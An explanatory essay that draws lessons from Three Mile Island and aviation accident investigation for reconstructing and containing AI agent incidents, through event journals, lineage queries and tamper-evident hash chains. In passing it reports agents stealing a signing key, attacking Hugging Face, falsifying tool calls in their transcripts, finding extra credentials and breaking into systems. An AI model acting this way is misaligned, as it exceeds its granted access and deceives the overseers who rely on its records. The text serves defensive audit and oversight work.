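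3. If the core stays hot, the crew releases steam from the steam generators. This cools the reactor and lowers its pressure until other tanks and pumps can push water in.
4. If that fails too, it restarts the main coolant pumps and, as a last resort, opens the relief valves.
5. Once the temperature has fallen far enough, it returns to the earlier procedure.

None of these steps requires the crew to know why the core overheated.

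The guidelines also restrict when a crew may reduce injection. The pressurizer level must be high enough, the pressure must be stable or rising, and the steam generators must be able to remove heat. The coolant must also be safely below its boiling point, which depends on the pressure *P*:

$$\text{margin} = T_{\text{boil}}(P) - T_{\text{coolant}}$$

The crew at Three Mile Island cut the injection after 4½ minutes, when the water level was the only reading that met its condition for doing so. Pressure was falling, the steam generators had boiled dry, and the margin to boiling would reach zero within about a minute. The control room displayed pressure and temperature separately, and nothing showed that the two readings together meant boiling. By concentrating on whether the system was full, the operators protected inventory, the last function on the list, at the expense of core cooling, the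 second.

An early review, *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines. Volume I*, concluded that this approach could work in theory, but that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, which might lead to an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response. Its companion, *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency-procedure guidelines. Volume II*, applied the method to Westinghouse plants before the instructions for restoring the functions were complete, so it could not show how well those instructions would work. In practice, crews still try to identify the accident and follow the instructions specific to it when they can, while somebody checks the trees separately. A wrong diagnosis does less damage this way because the trees don't depend on it.

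### An analogy for logs: recording the effect

An agent's log can mislead its readers much as the valve's light did. A tool call that returns "success" may mean only that another program accepted the request. Google's Gemini CLI lost a user's files because it proceeded as if a command to create a folder had worked. People containing an incident can make the same mistake, as OpenAI did when it recorded its research model's family as shut down while one version was still running.

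For any important action, operators should therefore record the request, the reply, and a later reading of the system the action was supposed to change. The reading should come from a source other than the program that carried out the action. For a refund, that could be the payment company's statement rather than the agent's report that it sent the money. This check takes extra time, and a reading taken too early may miss a change still in progress. It also helps only if staff believe it. At Three Mile Island, the drain-pipe temperature was an independent check on the relief valve, but the plant's operators explained it away.

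### An analogy for containment: a safe state without a diagnosis

The nearest equivalent of keeping the core cool is for staff to restrict an agent before they understand its behaviour, for example by revoking its credentials and suspending all writes. OpenAI's rule that staff pause an activity if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes is based on the same idea.

This analogy is weaker than the one about logs. Engineers have studied a reactor's few safe states for decades, and the same six functions apply in every accident, but an agent may be doing a different task every hour. Suppose an agent is replacing the passwords on a shop's servers. It has changed the password for the payment database but hasn't yet given the new one to the checkout program. If staff revoke the agent's credentials then, the shop can't take payments.

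Whether to stop first depends partly on how long a diagnosis would take. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is doing harm, *h* the harm per minute, *T* the minutes needed for a diagnosis, and *c* the cost of interrupting the task. Stopping now costs *c*. Waiting costs nothing if the agent is harmless, and *hT* + *c* if it isn't, because staff then have to stop it anyway. Stopping now is cheaper on average if

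$$(1-p)\,c < p\,h\,T$$

With invented values of 20% for *p*, $500 a minute for *h* and $2,000 for *c*, the two choices cost the same when a diagnosis takes 16 minutes. If it would take an hour, staff should stop the agent at once. If they could reconstruct its actions in five minutes, they would do better to wait. (The formula assumes that the diagnosis is always right and that an interruption costs the same later.)

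Operators can make stopping less disruptive by deciding beforehand where each task can safely pause, and what a person must finish if it stops elsewhere. They also need to check that the safe state has taken effect. Revoking an agent's known credentials does little if it has others, as OpenAI's agents did after stealing the key that signed login tokens. An agent can also still read private data when its writes are suspended.

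### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce serious accidents however carefully people run them. In these systems, small faults interact in ways nobody foresaw, which Perrow called complexity, and spread before anyone can intervene, which he called tight coupling. Three Mile Island was his leading example. Researchers of high-reliability organisations, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people did complex, dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They attributed this to constant training, attention to small errors, and letting the people with the most knowledge make decisions in an emergency.

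If Perrow is right, AI companies should spend first on separating systems, delaying irreversible actions and limiting what an agent can reach. Reconstruction would still help explain an accident, but it would often come too late to contain one, and extra monitoring could add to the confusion, as the alarms did. On the other view, companies should spend heavily on reconstructing near misses, because an organisation that understands its small failures can prevent larger ones.

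The President's Commission concluded that such an accident was "eventually inevitable", but unlike Perrow, it blamed problems that people can correct: poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and operators there had also interfered with the injection. The reactor was running at only 9% power and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious harm. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, one of the company's engineers warned that the same error could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances and urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

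This supports the high-reliability researchers' case for studying near misses, but only if someone is responsible for acting on the findings. OpenAI had a similar gap in 2026, when its responders found the agents' message board but the news never reached the leaders who let the evaluations resume.

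## Aviation: flight recorders and the Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators at Three Mile Island depended on a recorder that the reactor's maker had happened to leave in place. Airliners carry recorders by law, and independent investigators read them after an accident. Yet after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, investigators learned roughly what had gone wrong, and other 737 MAXs still kept flying for months until a second one crashed.

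### What the recorders keep

An airliner has two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, control positions and engine settings, at least 88 of them on US airliners built since August 2002. The cockpit voice recorder stores radio traffic, the pilots' conversation and any other sound that reaches its microphones. Investigators can even estimate engine speed from the noise, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). They use the data recorder to see what the aircraft did and the voice recorder to help explain why the crew acted as they did.

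Each recorder keeps its memory in an armoured case, usually near the aircraft's tail. To pass certification, the case must survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, and the pressure of deep water. A beacon on the case sends sound pulses under water for at least 30 days, or 90 on newer models.

After a serious accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, normally takes the recorders and reads them in its own laboratory. Elsewhere, the country where the accident happened usually leads the investigation. The FAA can get the data from the NTSB, but FAA rules forbid the agency to use a voice recording to fine pilots or take away their licences. US law also bars the NTSB from publishing the audio, but the board releases the relevant parts of a transcript.

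### The lost recording of Alaska Airlines 1282

Both recorders write over their oldest data when the memory is full. A data recorder must hold at least 25 hours, but until recently a voice recorder had to hold only two. A crash usually cuts the power, which preserves the last two hours of audio. If the aircraft lands safely, the voice recorder keeps running until someone switches it off, usually by pulling its circuit breaker.

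On 5 January 2024, a Boeing 737-9 (one of the MAX models) lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, while climbing out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. Two days later the NTSB's chair announced that the voice recorder had been "completely overwritten", the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The airline's manual required the pilots to pull the recorder's circuit breaker if possible, but they didn't, and maintenance staff arrived too late to save the recording.

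If a recorder holds *R* hours, the sound of an event survives only if someone stops the recorder soon enough:

$$t_{\text{stop}} - t_{\text{event}} \le R$$

The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) puts the blowout at about 5:12 p.m. and the start of the surviving audio at 6:31 p.m. Because the recorder kept only two hours of audio, the staff had until 7:12 p.m., more than an hour and a half after landing, to save the recording of the blowout. With a 25-hour recorder, they would have had until the following evening.

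The loss of the cockpit voice recording did limited damage to the investigation. The data recorder was intact, and investigators found from the wreckage that four bolts had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft. But the captain and a flight attendant could not hear each other over the interphone, and without the recording the NTSB could not determine whether noise was the only reason, so it could not say whether crews needed different equipment, procedures or training.

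The door plug's removal record was also missing, and this mattered more. Boeing required workers to create one whenever they opened a door plug, and it would have prompted an inspection after they closed it. Nobody created the record, so nobody inspected the plug, and the NTSB never established who had opened it.

Recordings of near misses are especially likely to be lost, because the aircraft often keeps flying and records over them. The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that were harmed by overwritten audio. Ten of them concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be, and in three of those ten the NTSB notes that it was notified late. A longer retention period helps, but someone also needs to be responsible for suspending deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident. The same is true of AI transcripts kept for only 30 days.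 Alaska Airlines has since given dispatchers and maintenance controllers a share of this responsibility, so it no longer rests solely with two pilots who have just handled an emergency.

### The 25-hour rule

An Air Canada jet nearly landed on an occupied taxiway in San Francisco, and its voice recorder overwrote the audio before the airline's officials realised how serious the event was. The NTSB then recommended 25-hour recorders in October 2018. Europe has required them on new large aircraft since 2021. The US Congress passed a requirement in 2024, and the FAA issued its rule in February 2026. The FAA's August 2026 notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, sets out the deadlines.

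| Aircraft that must carry a voice recorder | When 25 hours becomes compulsory |
|---|---|
| New airliners | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| New aircraft of 27,000 kg or more with at most 29 passenger seats, outside scheduled airline service | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| New lighter aircraft outside scheduled airline service | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airliners | By 16 May 2030 |

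Memory no longer limits recording time. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the cost of a new aircraft. Replacing the recorders in the existing fleet would cost roughly $580 million for the equipment alone. The FAA did not include this replacement in its own rule, though Congress had already required it for airliners.

Pilots' unions objected on privacy grounds because a 25-hour recording can include conversations from earlier, unrelated flights. They feared that pilots worried about discipline would speak less freely in the cockpit. The FAA replied that its own use of recordings is restricted, but it conceded that it cannot control what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back, so the unions' fear about employers remains unanswered.

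### What the Lion Air recorder showed

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Divers recovered the data recorder three days later, and within days its data indicated a fault in the aircraft's automatic controls.

The fault began with a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and stops producing enough lift. Boeing had given the MAX a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle appeared too large. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. On flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

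The main account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it is harsh towards Boeing and the FAA, but much of its evidence comes from their own documents.

On 6 November, eight days after the crash, Boeing warned airlines in a bulletin that false sensor readings could push the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time, and the movement could start again five seconds after a pilot corrected it. Boeing told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, a tail surface that moves without a command, and turn off two switches. The FAA issued an emergency directive with similar instructions the next day.

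Neither document mentioned MCAS. Most MAX pilots did not learn of it until Boeing described it in a message to airlines on 10 November. The FAA had deleted the name from a draft of its directive. It later explained that an unfamiliar name might confuse a crew who needed to recognise the runaway stabilizer and respond, whatever the cause.

This resembles the symptom-based procedures that nuclear plants adopted after Three Mile Island, and is a reasonable argument if the symptoms are recognisable. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that they weren't, because the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer and the directive's long list of possible warnings did not identify the failure. She also criticised the directive for requiring no training.

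### The estimate of 15 more crashes

In a risk analysis completed on 3 December 2018, the FAA predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's estimated 30-year life. That prediction assumed MCAS was "left uncorrected", in the committee's words as quoted by FlightGlobal, but the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019.

A simplified version of the calculation shows why the FAA may have thought it could wait. Let *N* be the number of aircraft, *T* the number of years, *f* the yearly rate of sensor faults per aircraft that trigger MCAS, and *p* the share of crews who fail to recover. The expected number of crashes is

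$$E = N \times T \times f \times p$$

The FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to the fault. For 15 crashes to occur in 30 years, the fault rate *f* must be about 0.01 per aircraft per year, or one fault per aircraft in about 96 years. For the 387 MAX aircraft that existed by March 2019, the expected number of crashes *E* over the seven months to July is about 0.02, so the chance of another crash before the fix would have been around 2%.

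That figure depends heavily on *p*. If one crew in ten failed, the chance of a crash before July would be about 21%, and if half failed, the expected number of crashes would be more than one. The FAA had little reason to be confident that only one crew in 100 would fail. Two crews had faced the fault in the Lion Air aircraft. The first recovered, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and the second crashed the next day. Neither crew had seen the directive, so later crews could be expected to do better. But Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, and one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

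An FAA review board in Seattle saw the analysis on 11 December, but the aircraft kept flying. The committee could not establish which senior leaders knew about the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with its details. In February 2019, he and colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes.

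Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA later in 2019, told the committee that the agency had not known the root cause at the time. His later written answers undermine this defence. He wrote that after the Lion Air crash the FAA knew a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and that it had already decided MCAS needed a design change when it issued the directive. The AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019) reports his other defence, that the FAA believed the directive was enough for the time being. This defence is more credible because it describes a judgement about risk that turned out badly.

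### The grounding

On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the Lion Air crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded its MAX aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. Canada and the United States grounded the MAX on 13 March, before anyone had read the Ethiopian aircraft's recorders.

The North American regulators relied instead on tracking data. Airliners broadcast their position, altitude and speed, and satellites can pick up the signals. A refined version of the track showed that flight 302 had climbed and descended in a pattern similar to flight 610's. The FAA also cited evidence from the wreckage. The track contained far less information than a flight recorder and nothing about the angle-of-attack sensor or MCAS, but the similarity between the two crashes was enough to justify grounding the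 fleet.

After Lion Air, by contrast, the FAA had much better evidence about the mechanism but didn't use its power to ground the aircraft. Indonesian investigators had access to the recorder but no power to ground the MAX worldwide. The FAA could ground US aircraft, and other regulators would probably have followed, but it was free to weigh its estimate against its confidence in pilots. OpenAI's on-call staff had similar freedom in June 2026, when they let the ExploitGym evaluation continue. A rule set in advance could have obliged the FAA to act, for example by requiring a grounding unless tests with ordinary airline crews supported the assumption that 99 out of 100 would recover.

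The door-plug accident shows how quickly the FAA can act. On 6 January 2024, the day after the blowout and before anyone knew why the plug had failed, it issued an emergency directive grounding 737-9s with the same kind of plug until they were inspected. The decision was easier than the one in 2018 because an inspection could clear each aircraft within hours, whereas the MCAS fault was in every MAX and needed new software.

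### Proposals to copy aviation for AI

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system have an "ethical black box", the equivalent of a flight data recorder, to continuously store sensor data and relevant internal state data. They argued that investigators would need these records to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that no one could be held responsible without them.

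Companies that run AI agents often already have something similar to a flight recorder. A transcript that includes the agent's reasoning is in some ways more informative than a cockpit recording, though the company that made the agent usually controls the transcript. AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, which can issue subpoenas. METR and Redwood Research, for instance, investigated OpenAI's agents by invitation and under limits OpenAI set.

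CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommended an independent agency that would investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a larger role for government, in which AI providers would have to notify an agency of incidents and the agency would help change their security and safety procedures to prevent more.

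In 2026, Michelle Sipics, a fellow of the Aspen Policy Academy, made a smaller proposal. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes her plan for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which gives some companies exemptions from state rules while they test AI products. Officials, developers and outside experts would investigate incidents together, and participating companies would pledge to publish the findings. Like aviation investigations, the process would focus on causes and prevention rather than enforcement.

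That emphasis encourages people to be candid, but the NTSB can only recommend changes and depends on others to make them. It urged the FAA to require 25-hour recorders more than seven years before the FAA issued its rule, and has asked for compulsory child seats on aircraft for over three decades without success. An AI agency designed like the NTSB would also need a regulator that could order a developer to stop running a model, and a rule for when the regulator must do so.

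### Whether the comparison holds

Critics of the aviation model can point out that accidents are rare and aircraft are standardised, so one investigation can benefit thousands of nearly identical planes, whereas AI systems may change every week and fail in many small ways. The NTSB took almost 18 months to publish its final report on the door plug, and in that time an AI developer might have replaced the model under investigation several times.

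Proponents reply that investigations improve much more than a particular design. Sipics says that aviation has used their findings to change pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance as well as the aircraft. The door-plug report supports her. Its finding about four bolts concerns one type of aircraft, but it also found that Boeing had failed for at least ten years to fix problems with its procedure for recording removed parts. Such a weakness can outlast many versions of a product. At AI companies, the failures to read transcripts and to pass warnings to decision-makers were also organisational, and replacing the model would not have fixed them.

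The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, credits aviation's safety record largely to the systematic study of past accidents. On that view, accidents became rare partly because people investigated them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds, citing normal accident theory, that severe AI incidents are inevitable over time, which is a reason to prepare for them. But the theory is awkward for advocates of investigation, because Charles Perrow, who proposed it, doubted that learning from accidents could prevent the next one in the systems it describes.

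The reply is weaker when the fault lies in the model's behaviour. A finding about how one model interprets evidence may not apply to its successor, and a final report after 18 months would be little help to people running the current version. Investigators could publish preliminary findings much sooner, as Indonesian investigators did within eight days of the Lion Air crash. They would also need the model itself. An outside investigator could repeat Anthropic's reruns of its 2026 break-ins, for example, only if Anthropic had kept the same model versions. A retention rule for AI would therefore have to cover models as well as transcripts.

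## Keeping a journal from which an agent's actions can be reconstructed

Regulators specify what an airliner must record, so investigators know what data to expect from a recorder they recover. Operators of AI agents mostly have to decide for themselves what an event journal should contain, and they have to decide before an incident because they can't reliably add missing fields to old entries.

### What each entry contains

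Programs can add entries to an event journal but cannot change or remove them. Each entry has eight fields and a number that shows its place in the order even if a clock is wrong. The examples come from an invented agent that updates prices for an online shop.

| Field | Example | What an investigator can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run | P1 | Separate this task from others running at the same time |
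| Parent run | None; a manager started it | Follow work from one agent to another |
| Time | 09:02:11 UTC | Match the entry with other companies' records |
| Model and configuration version | Model 4.1, system prompt 12 | Tell whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Inputs seen | Price list, version 7 | Trace a mistake to its source |
| Authority used | The key named "catalogue", which permits price changes | Tell whether the agent had permission, or which key to cancel |
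| Action intended | Set the kettle's price to $4.90 | Know what the agent was attempting if the call fails |
| Result observed | The database confirms the change, and a later reading shows $4.90 | Tell whether anything changed |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar list. It separates the action the model proposed from the command that ran, which helps when the program around the model has altered a request. It also includes which automatic checks evaluated the request and which person, if any, approved it.

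Extra entries can't make up for a missing field. *Auditable Agents* includes a short proof that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, the record cannot show whether anyone broke the rule.

"Inputs seen" is the hardest field to fill in correctly. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the surrounding program usually replaces the older part with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which such summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints users set. If a summary left out an instruction, an investigator who finds it in the full transcript may wrongly conclude that the model ignored it. The journal therefore needs to identify the text the model received at each step, including any summary.

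### Intention first, result afterwards

The recorder handles each tool call in four steps:

1. The model requests an action.
2. The recorder writes the intention, with a unique identifier, and waits until the entry is safely on disk.
3. The surrounding program carries out the action.
4. The recorder writes the result under the same identifier.

If the program crashes after the second step, the journal contains an intention without a result. Staff can't tell from this whether the action took place, but they know which action to check and in which system. If the recorder wrote only after the action, the same crash could leave a changed database and no journal entry.

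*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes the journal as a reusable pattern with one entry before each action, another after it, and a separate one for errors. The paper's short code sample omits the session and time from the error entry. A working journal needs an identifier in that entry too, or staff can't match the error to the intended action when two similar calls are running.

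### Why the model's output must be stored

Engineers can often reproduce a fault in ordinary software by running the program again with the same inputs. This is unreliable with a language model, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Small numerical differences between servers can also change the choice, and the developer may have withdrawn the model. If each step of a run has an independent probability *q* of coming out the same, the probability of reproducing all *n* steps is

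$$P(\text{same run}) = q^n$$

Even with *q* at 99%, a run of 200 steps would repeat exactly only about 13% of the time, so the recorder has to store each model output as a separate event.

Rerunning a model is still useful for experiments. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes "mock replay", in which a new model works through an old case using the recorded tool results. Engineers can see whether it reaches the same conclusion without touching live systems. The method has trouble when the new model makes a tool call that the old one never made, because the journal contains no result for that call.

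### Rebuilding a past state

Most databases keep only the current value of each item. In event sourcing, the journal is the primary record, and a program calculates the current state from it. If *S*ₙ is the state after entry *n*, *e*ₙ is that entry, and *f* is the rule for applying an entry, then

$$S_n = f(S_{n-1},\, e_n)$$

To find out what the shop was charging at 09:00, staff apply every entry up to that time to an empty catalogue or a saved copy. The program that does this reads recorded results and never contacts the model or the outside world, because replaying a month of entries would otherwise resend that month's emails.

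Event sourcing recovers only changes recorded in the journal. If someone edits the database directly, the catalogue rebuilt from the journal will differ from the real one, and staff can tell from the difference that something bypassed the journal.

Agents also store information in forms that are harder to rebuild. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that retain information between tasks, points out that a vector index, which finds stored text by similarity of meaning, cannot be replayed to an earlier moment. An append-only journal can be replayed, but deleting its old entries breaks the links to whatever came from them.

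### Lineage as a graph

Replaying events shows what the catalogue contained, but not which items came from a particular mistake. To trace those items, the journal needs to record lineage, the links from each piece of data back to its sources and forward to its uses.

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a common vocabulary for lineage. An *entity* is a thing, such as one version of a price list. An *activity*, such as updating a record, happens over time and uses or generates entities. An *agent* is anyone or anything responsible for an activity, such as a person, a company or a program. The term is broader than "AI agent" and includes the manager who started a run.

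In the invented case below, a supplier's price list has a misplaced decimal point, so every price is a tenth of what it should be. The pricing agent (run P1) updates the shop's records and gives a summary to a marketing agent (run M1). The number after each name is its version, and each row combines an intention with its result.

| Entry | Run | Parent run | Activity | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
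| 1 | P1 | None | Download the price list | supplier-file | prices-7 |
| 2 | P1 | None | Set the kettle's price to $4.90 | prices-7 | kettle-12 |
| 3 | P1 | None | Set the toaster's price to $3.50 | prices-7 | toaster-5 |
| 4 | P1 | None | Set the lamp's delivery time to three days | couriers-3 | lamp-9 |
| 5 | P1 | None | Summarise the price changes | kettle-12, toaster-5 | summary-1 |
| 6 | M1 | P1 | Write an offer | summary-1 | email-1 |
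| 7 | M1 | P1 | Send the offer to 3,000 customers | email-1 | mailing-1 |

The marketing agent never opened the price list, so a search of its transcript for the file's name would find nothing. The links still connect the two. If a table called `lineage` has one row for each pair of used and generated items, this database query lists everything affected:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE affected(item) AS (
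    SELECT 'prices-7'
  UNION
    SELECT lineage.generated
    FROM lineage
    JOIN affected ON lineage.used = affected.item
)
SELECT item FROM affected;
```

The query starts with the price list and adds everything an activity generated from it, which here means the kettle and toaster records. Repeating the search from each new result adds the summary, then the email, then the mailing. The query stops when a round finds nothing new. The lamp does not appear because its delivery time came from another file. Swapping the two columns reverses the search, so staff can trace a customer's complaint about the offer back to the supplier's file.

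The result depends on what counts as "used". The price list was still in the pricing agent's working text when the agent changed the lamp's delivery time, and a model can draw on anything in that text. If the journal links every action to everything the model had seen, the query will return the lamp, and after a long run it may return nearly everything. If the journal links each action only to the sources of the values in it, the query will return fewer actions but may miss some that the price list influenced indirectly. Operators can record and label both kinds of link, correct the direct effects first, then check the rest.

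Shah and Kathrotia describe the same problem with summaries. One item from an untrusted source makes a whole summary suspect, so they suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

The graph also ends where other programs stop recording links. Customers who bought kettles at $4.90 will appear in it only if the shop's checkout program saved the version of the record it used.

Ding and colleagues argue that audit and rollback "co-fail" because both need these links. Without the "Used" column, the shop's staff could neither explain the email nor list the records to correct. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 88 with auditing how an agent used it, and only 27 with rollback. The survey did not measure how often audit and rollback fail together in working systems, so the claim rests on a sound argument about design rather than on observed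 failures.

### Which records help to find a cause

Shah and Kathrotia tested how much different records help. Their recorder writes an entry whenever information moves between an agent's working text, its stored history, its long-term memory and the outside world. They compared 120 normal runs with 120 that contained a planted fault, such as a lost instruction or an approval the agent used twice. A program then traced each faulty run backwards to find the step where the fault began.

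| Records available | Faulty runs in which the program found the exact step |
|---|---|
| Trace based on the OpenTelemetry standard | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full records | 98.3% |
| Full records without lineage | 48.3% |
| Full records without authority and links to saved states | 65.0% |
| Full records without comparisons of text before and after a rewrite | 83.3% |

The test favours the full records, because its designers chose faults that arise where their recorder writes entries. Tool calls alone scored exactly one-sixth, which is the share of runs given to each of the six kinds of fault (20 runs each). A log of tool calls would probably do better on ordinary incidents, many of which involve a plainly wrong command. The drop from 98.3% to 48.3% when the same recorder runs without lineage is better evidence, although its size also depends on the mix of faults.

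### Detecting changes to the journal

Whoever administers the disk may be able to alter even an append-only journal. To make alterations visible, the recorder can use a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. If *H* is the hash function and *e*ᵢ is entry *i*, the recorder calculates

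$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of text. Each code depends on the previous one, and so on every earlier entry. In the version built by Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) for *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, the chain starts from a fixed value. A checking program recalculates the codes in order and reports the first that doesn't match.

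Suppose someone changes the kettle's price in entry 2 to hide the mistake. The recalculated *h*₂ no longer matches the stored one. If the person replaces *h*₂ as well, the mismatch moves to entry 3, and so on to the end of the journal. But someone who controls the whole journal can recalculate every code, because the hash function is public. The chain then reveals the change only if somebody else holds a copy of a recent code.

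Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a journal of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the two changes at the final entry because no later entry followed to reveal them. It exposed every swap of two entries but none of the ten "forks", in which someone continues the journal from an earlier point with different entries and valid codes.

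Adding a combined code for each batch of 100 entries caught the remaining edits and deletions. Catching the forks required publishing the batch codes where the operator could not change them, in this case on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network. Entries written since the last published code remain exposed. At one entry per second, that is up to 100 seconds of activity.

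Most operators don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper when both sides already trust it. They did not test these alternatives against their own system.

A valid chain shows that old entries have not changed since somebody outside received the code, but not that they were true. If the pricing agent falsely claims to have a manager's approval and the recorder copies the claim, the chain will preserve the false entry. The chain also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded, or guarantee entries written after an intruder has taken over the recorder's machine. *Auditable Agents* ranks protection from level 0, with none, to level 3, where the recorder digitally signs its entries so that outsiders can verify them, although a signature proves only which recorder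 wrote an entry.

### Keeping the recorder outside the agent's control

An agent that writes its own journal can omit an action or describe it wrongly, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion falsified tool calls in their transcripts. A separate program should therefore keep the journal, with its own credentials and storage the agent cannot change.

Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose a layer between agents and everything they use. The layer checks each request against the application's rules and produces the audit entries itself. Vispute and Kadam let the agent keep its own record, but they also keep three logs that the agent can read but not alter, covering messages to its tools, commands and file changes. After each run, a program scores how well these logs agree with the agent's record. It can detect, for example, that an agent reported searching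 a cloud provider's Montreal region when its request named Ashburn. Vispute and Kadam have not yet published results from a full evaluation.

Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that their recorder does not capture actions that bypass it. An operator can make a bypass less likely by giving the necessary credentials only to the recording layer, so that a request sent any other way fails. This protection fails if the agent finds another credential, as Crane's agent did at PocketOS.

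### Recording why the agent acted

Vispute and Kadam argue that saved states alone are not enough to reconstruct an agent's reasoning faithfully. They define a saved state as the messages so far, the program's internal values, and the tool calls with their results. They imagine two runs in which an agent investigates a failed database connection and checks whether the database is accepting connections. In one run the check is a step in a fixed plan, while in the other the agent makes it after recognising a code in the error message. The tool calls and saved states are identical in both runs, so they can't show which reason applied.

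Vispute and Kadam accept that a reader may find the reason for an action in the saved messages, since these include everything the model wrote. But the model may not have stated a reason, and free text from a thousand runs is hard to compare. Their Agent Execution Record therefore requires the agent to fill in separate fields at each step for what it intends, what it concluded from the result, and how that affects its plan. In one example, the agent intends to rule out a network fault, finds that the network addresses are correct, and decides to check the database next.

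*Agent Flight Recorder* leaves out reasoning because reasoning varies in form between models, may contain private material, and may be something a model's provider forbids customers to log. These are good reasons to exclude it from evidence for a dispute between companies, but incident investigators still need it. METR and Redwood Research needed it to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

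An operator can store the agent's reasoning separately, with tighter access, and treat it as the agent's claim rather than as fact. Even a reason the agent wrote before acting can be wrong, as Anthropic learned from Claude's break-ins.

### When the journal is missing

*Auditable Agents* reports an attempt to recover information when no usable log survives. The method slightly biases each agent's word choice in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later look for these patterns in a document written by several agents and estimate which agent wrote each part.

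In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' names from the text, it identified the agent in 21.5–24.5% of cases, compared with 0–4.2% for other methods. The method's score is close to the 17–25% expected from picking one of four to six agents at random, but the other methods scored far below that range, which suggests that the test required more than choosing one name.

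This could help a company that finds a harmful email and doesn't know which of its agents drafted it. It wouldn't show which tools the agents used or whether they had permission. The operator also has to add the patterns when the agents write the text, so an operator who didn't do this before an incident can't use the method afterward. The paper's evidence all comes from tools built by its authors, who have not yet audited a complete system from start to finish.

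### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI

Many companies already collect traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. A trace is a tree of spans. Each span records one operation's start and end, its named attributes and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, running an agent or a workflow, and using a tool. A companion document covers calls to a model. These conventions supply several of the journal's fields, including the time, the tool and the parent operation.

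Recording prompts and replies is optional, according to OpenObserve, a company that sells monitoring software. A trace may therefore show that an agent called a model but not the prompt or the reply. Two common practices also make traces unsafe as the only record. Software usually sends a span, the record of a single operation, when the operation ends, so a crash can destroy the span for the operation that caused it. Operators also often keep only a sample of traces to save money, which leaves gaps in the record of what led to each action.

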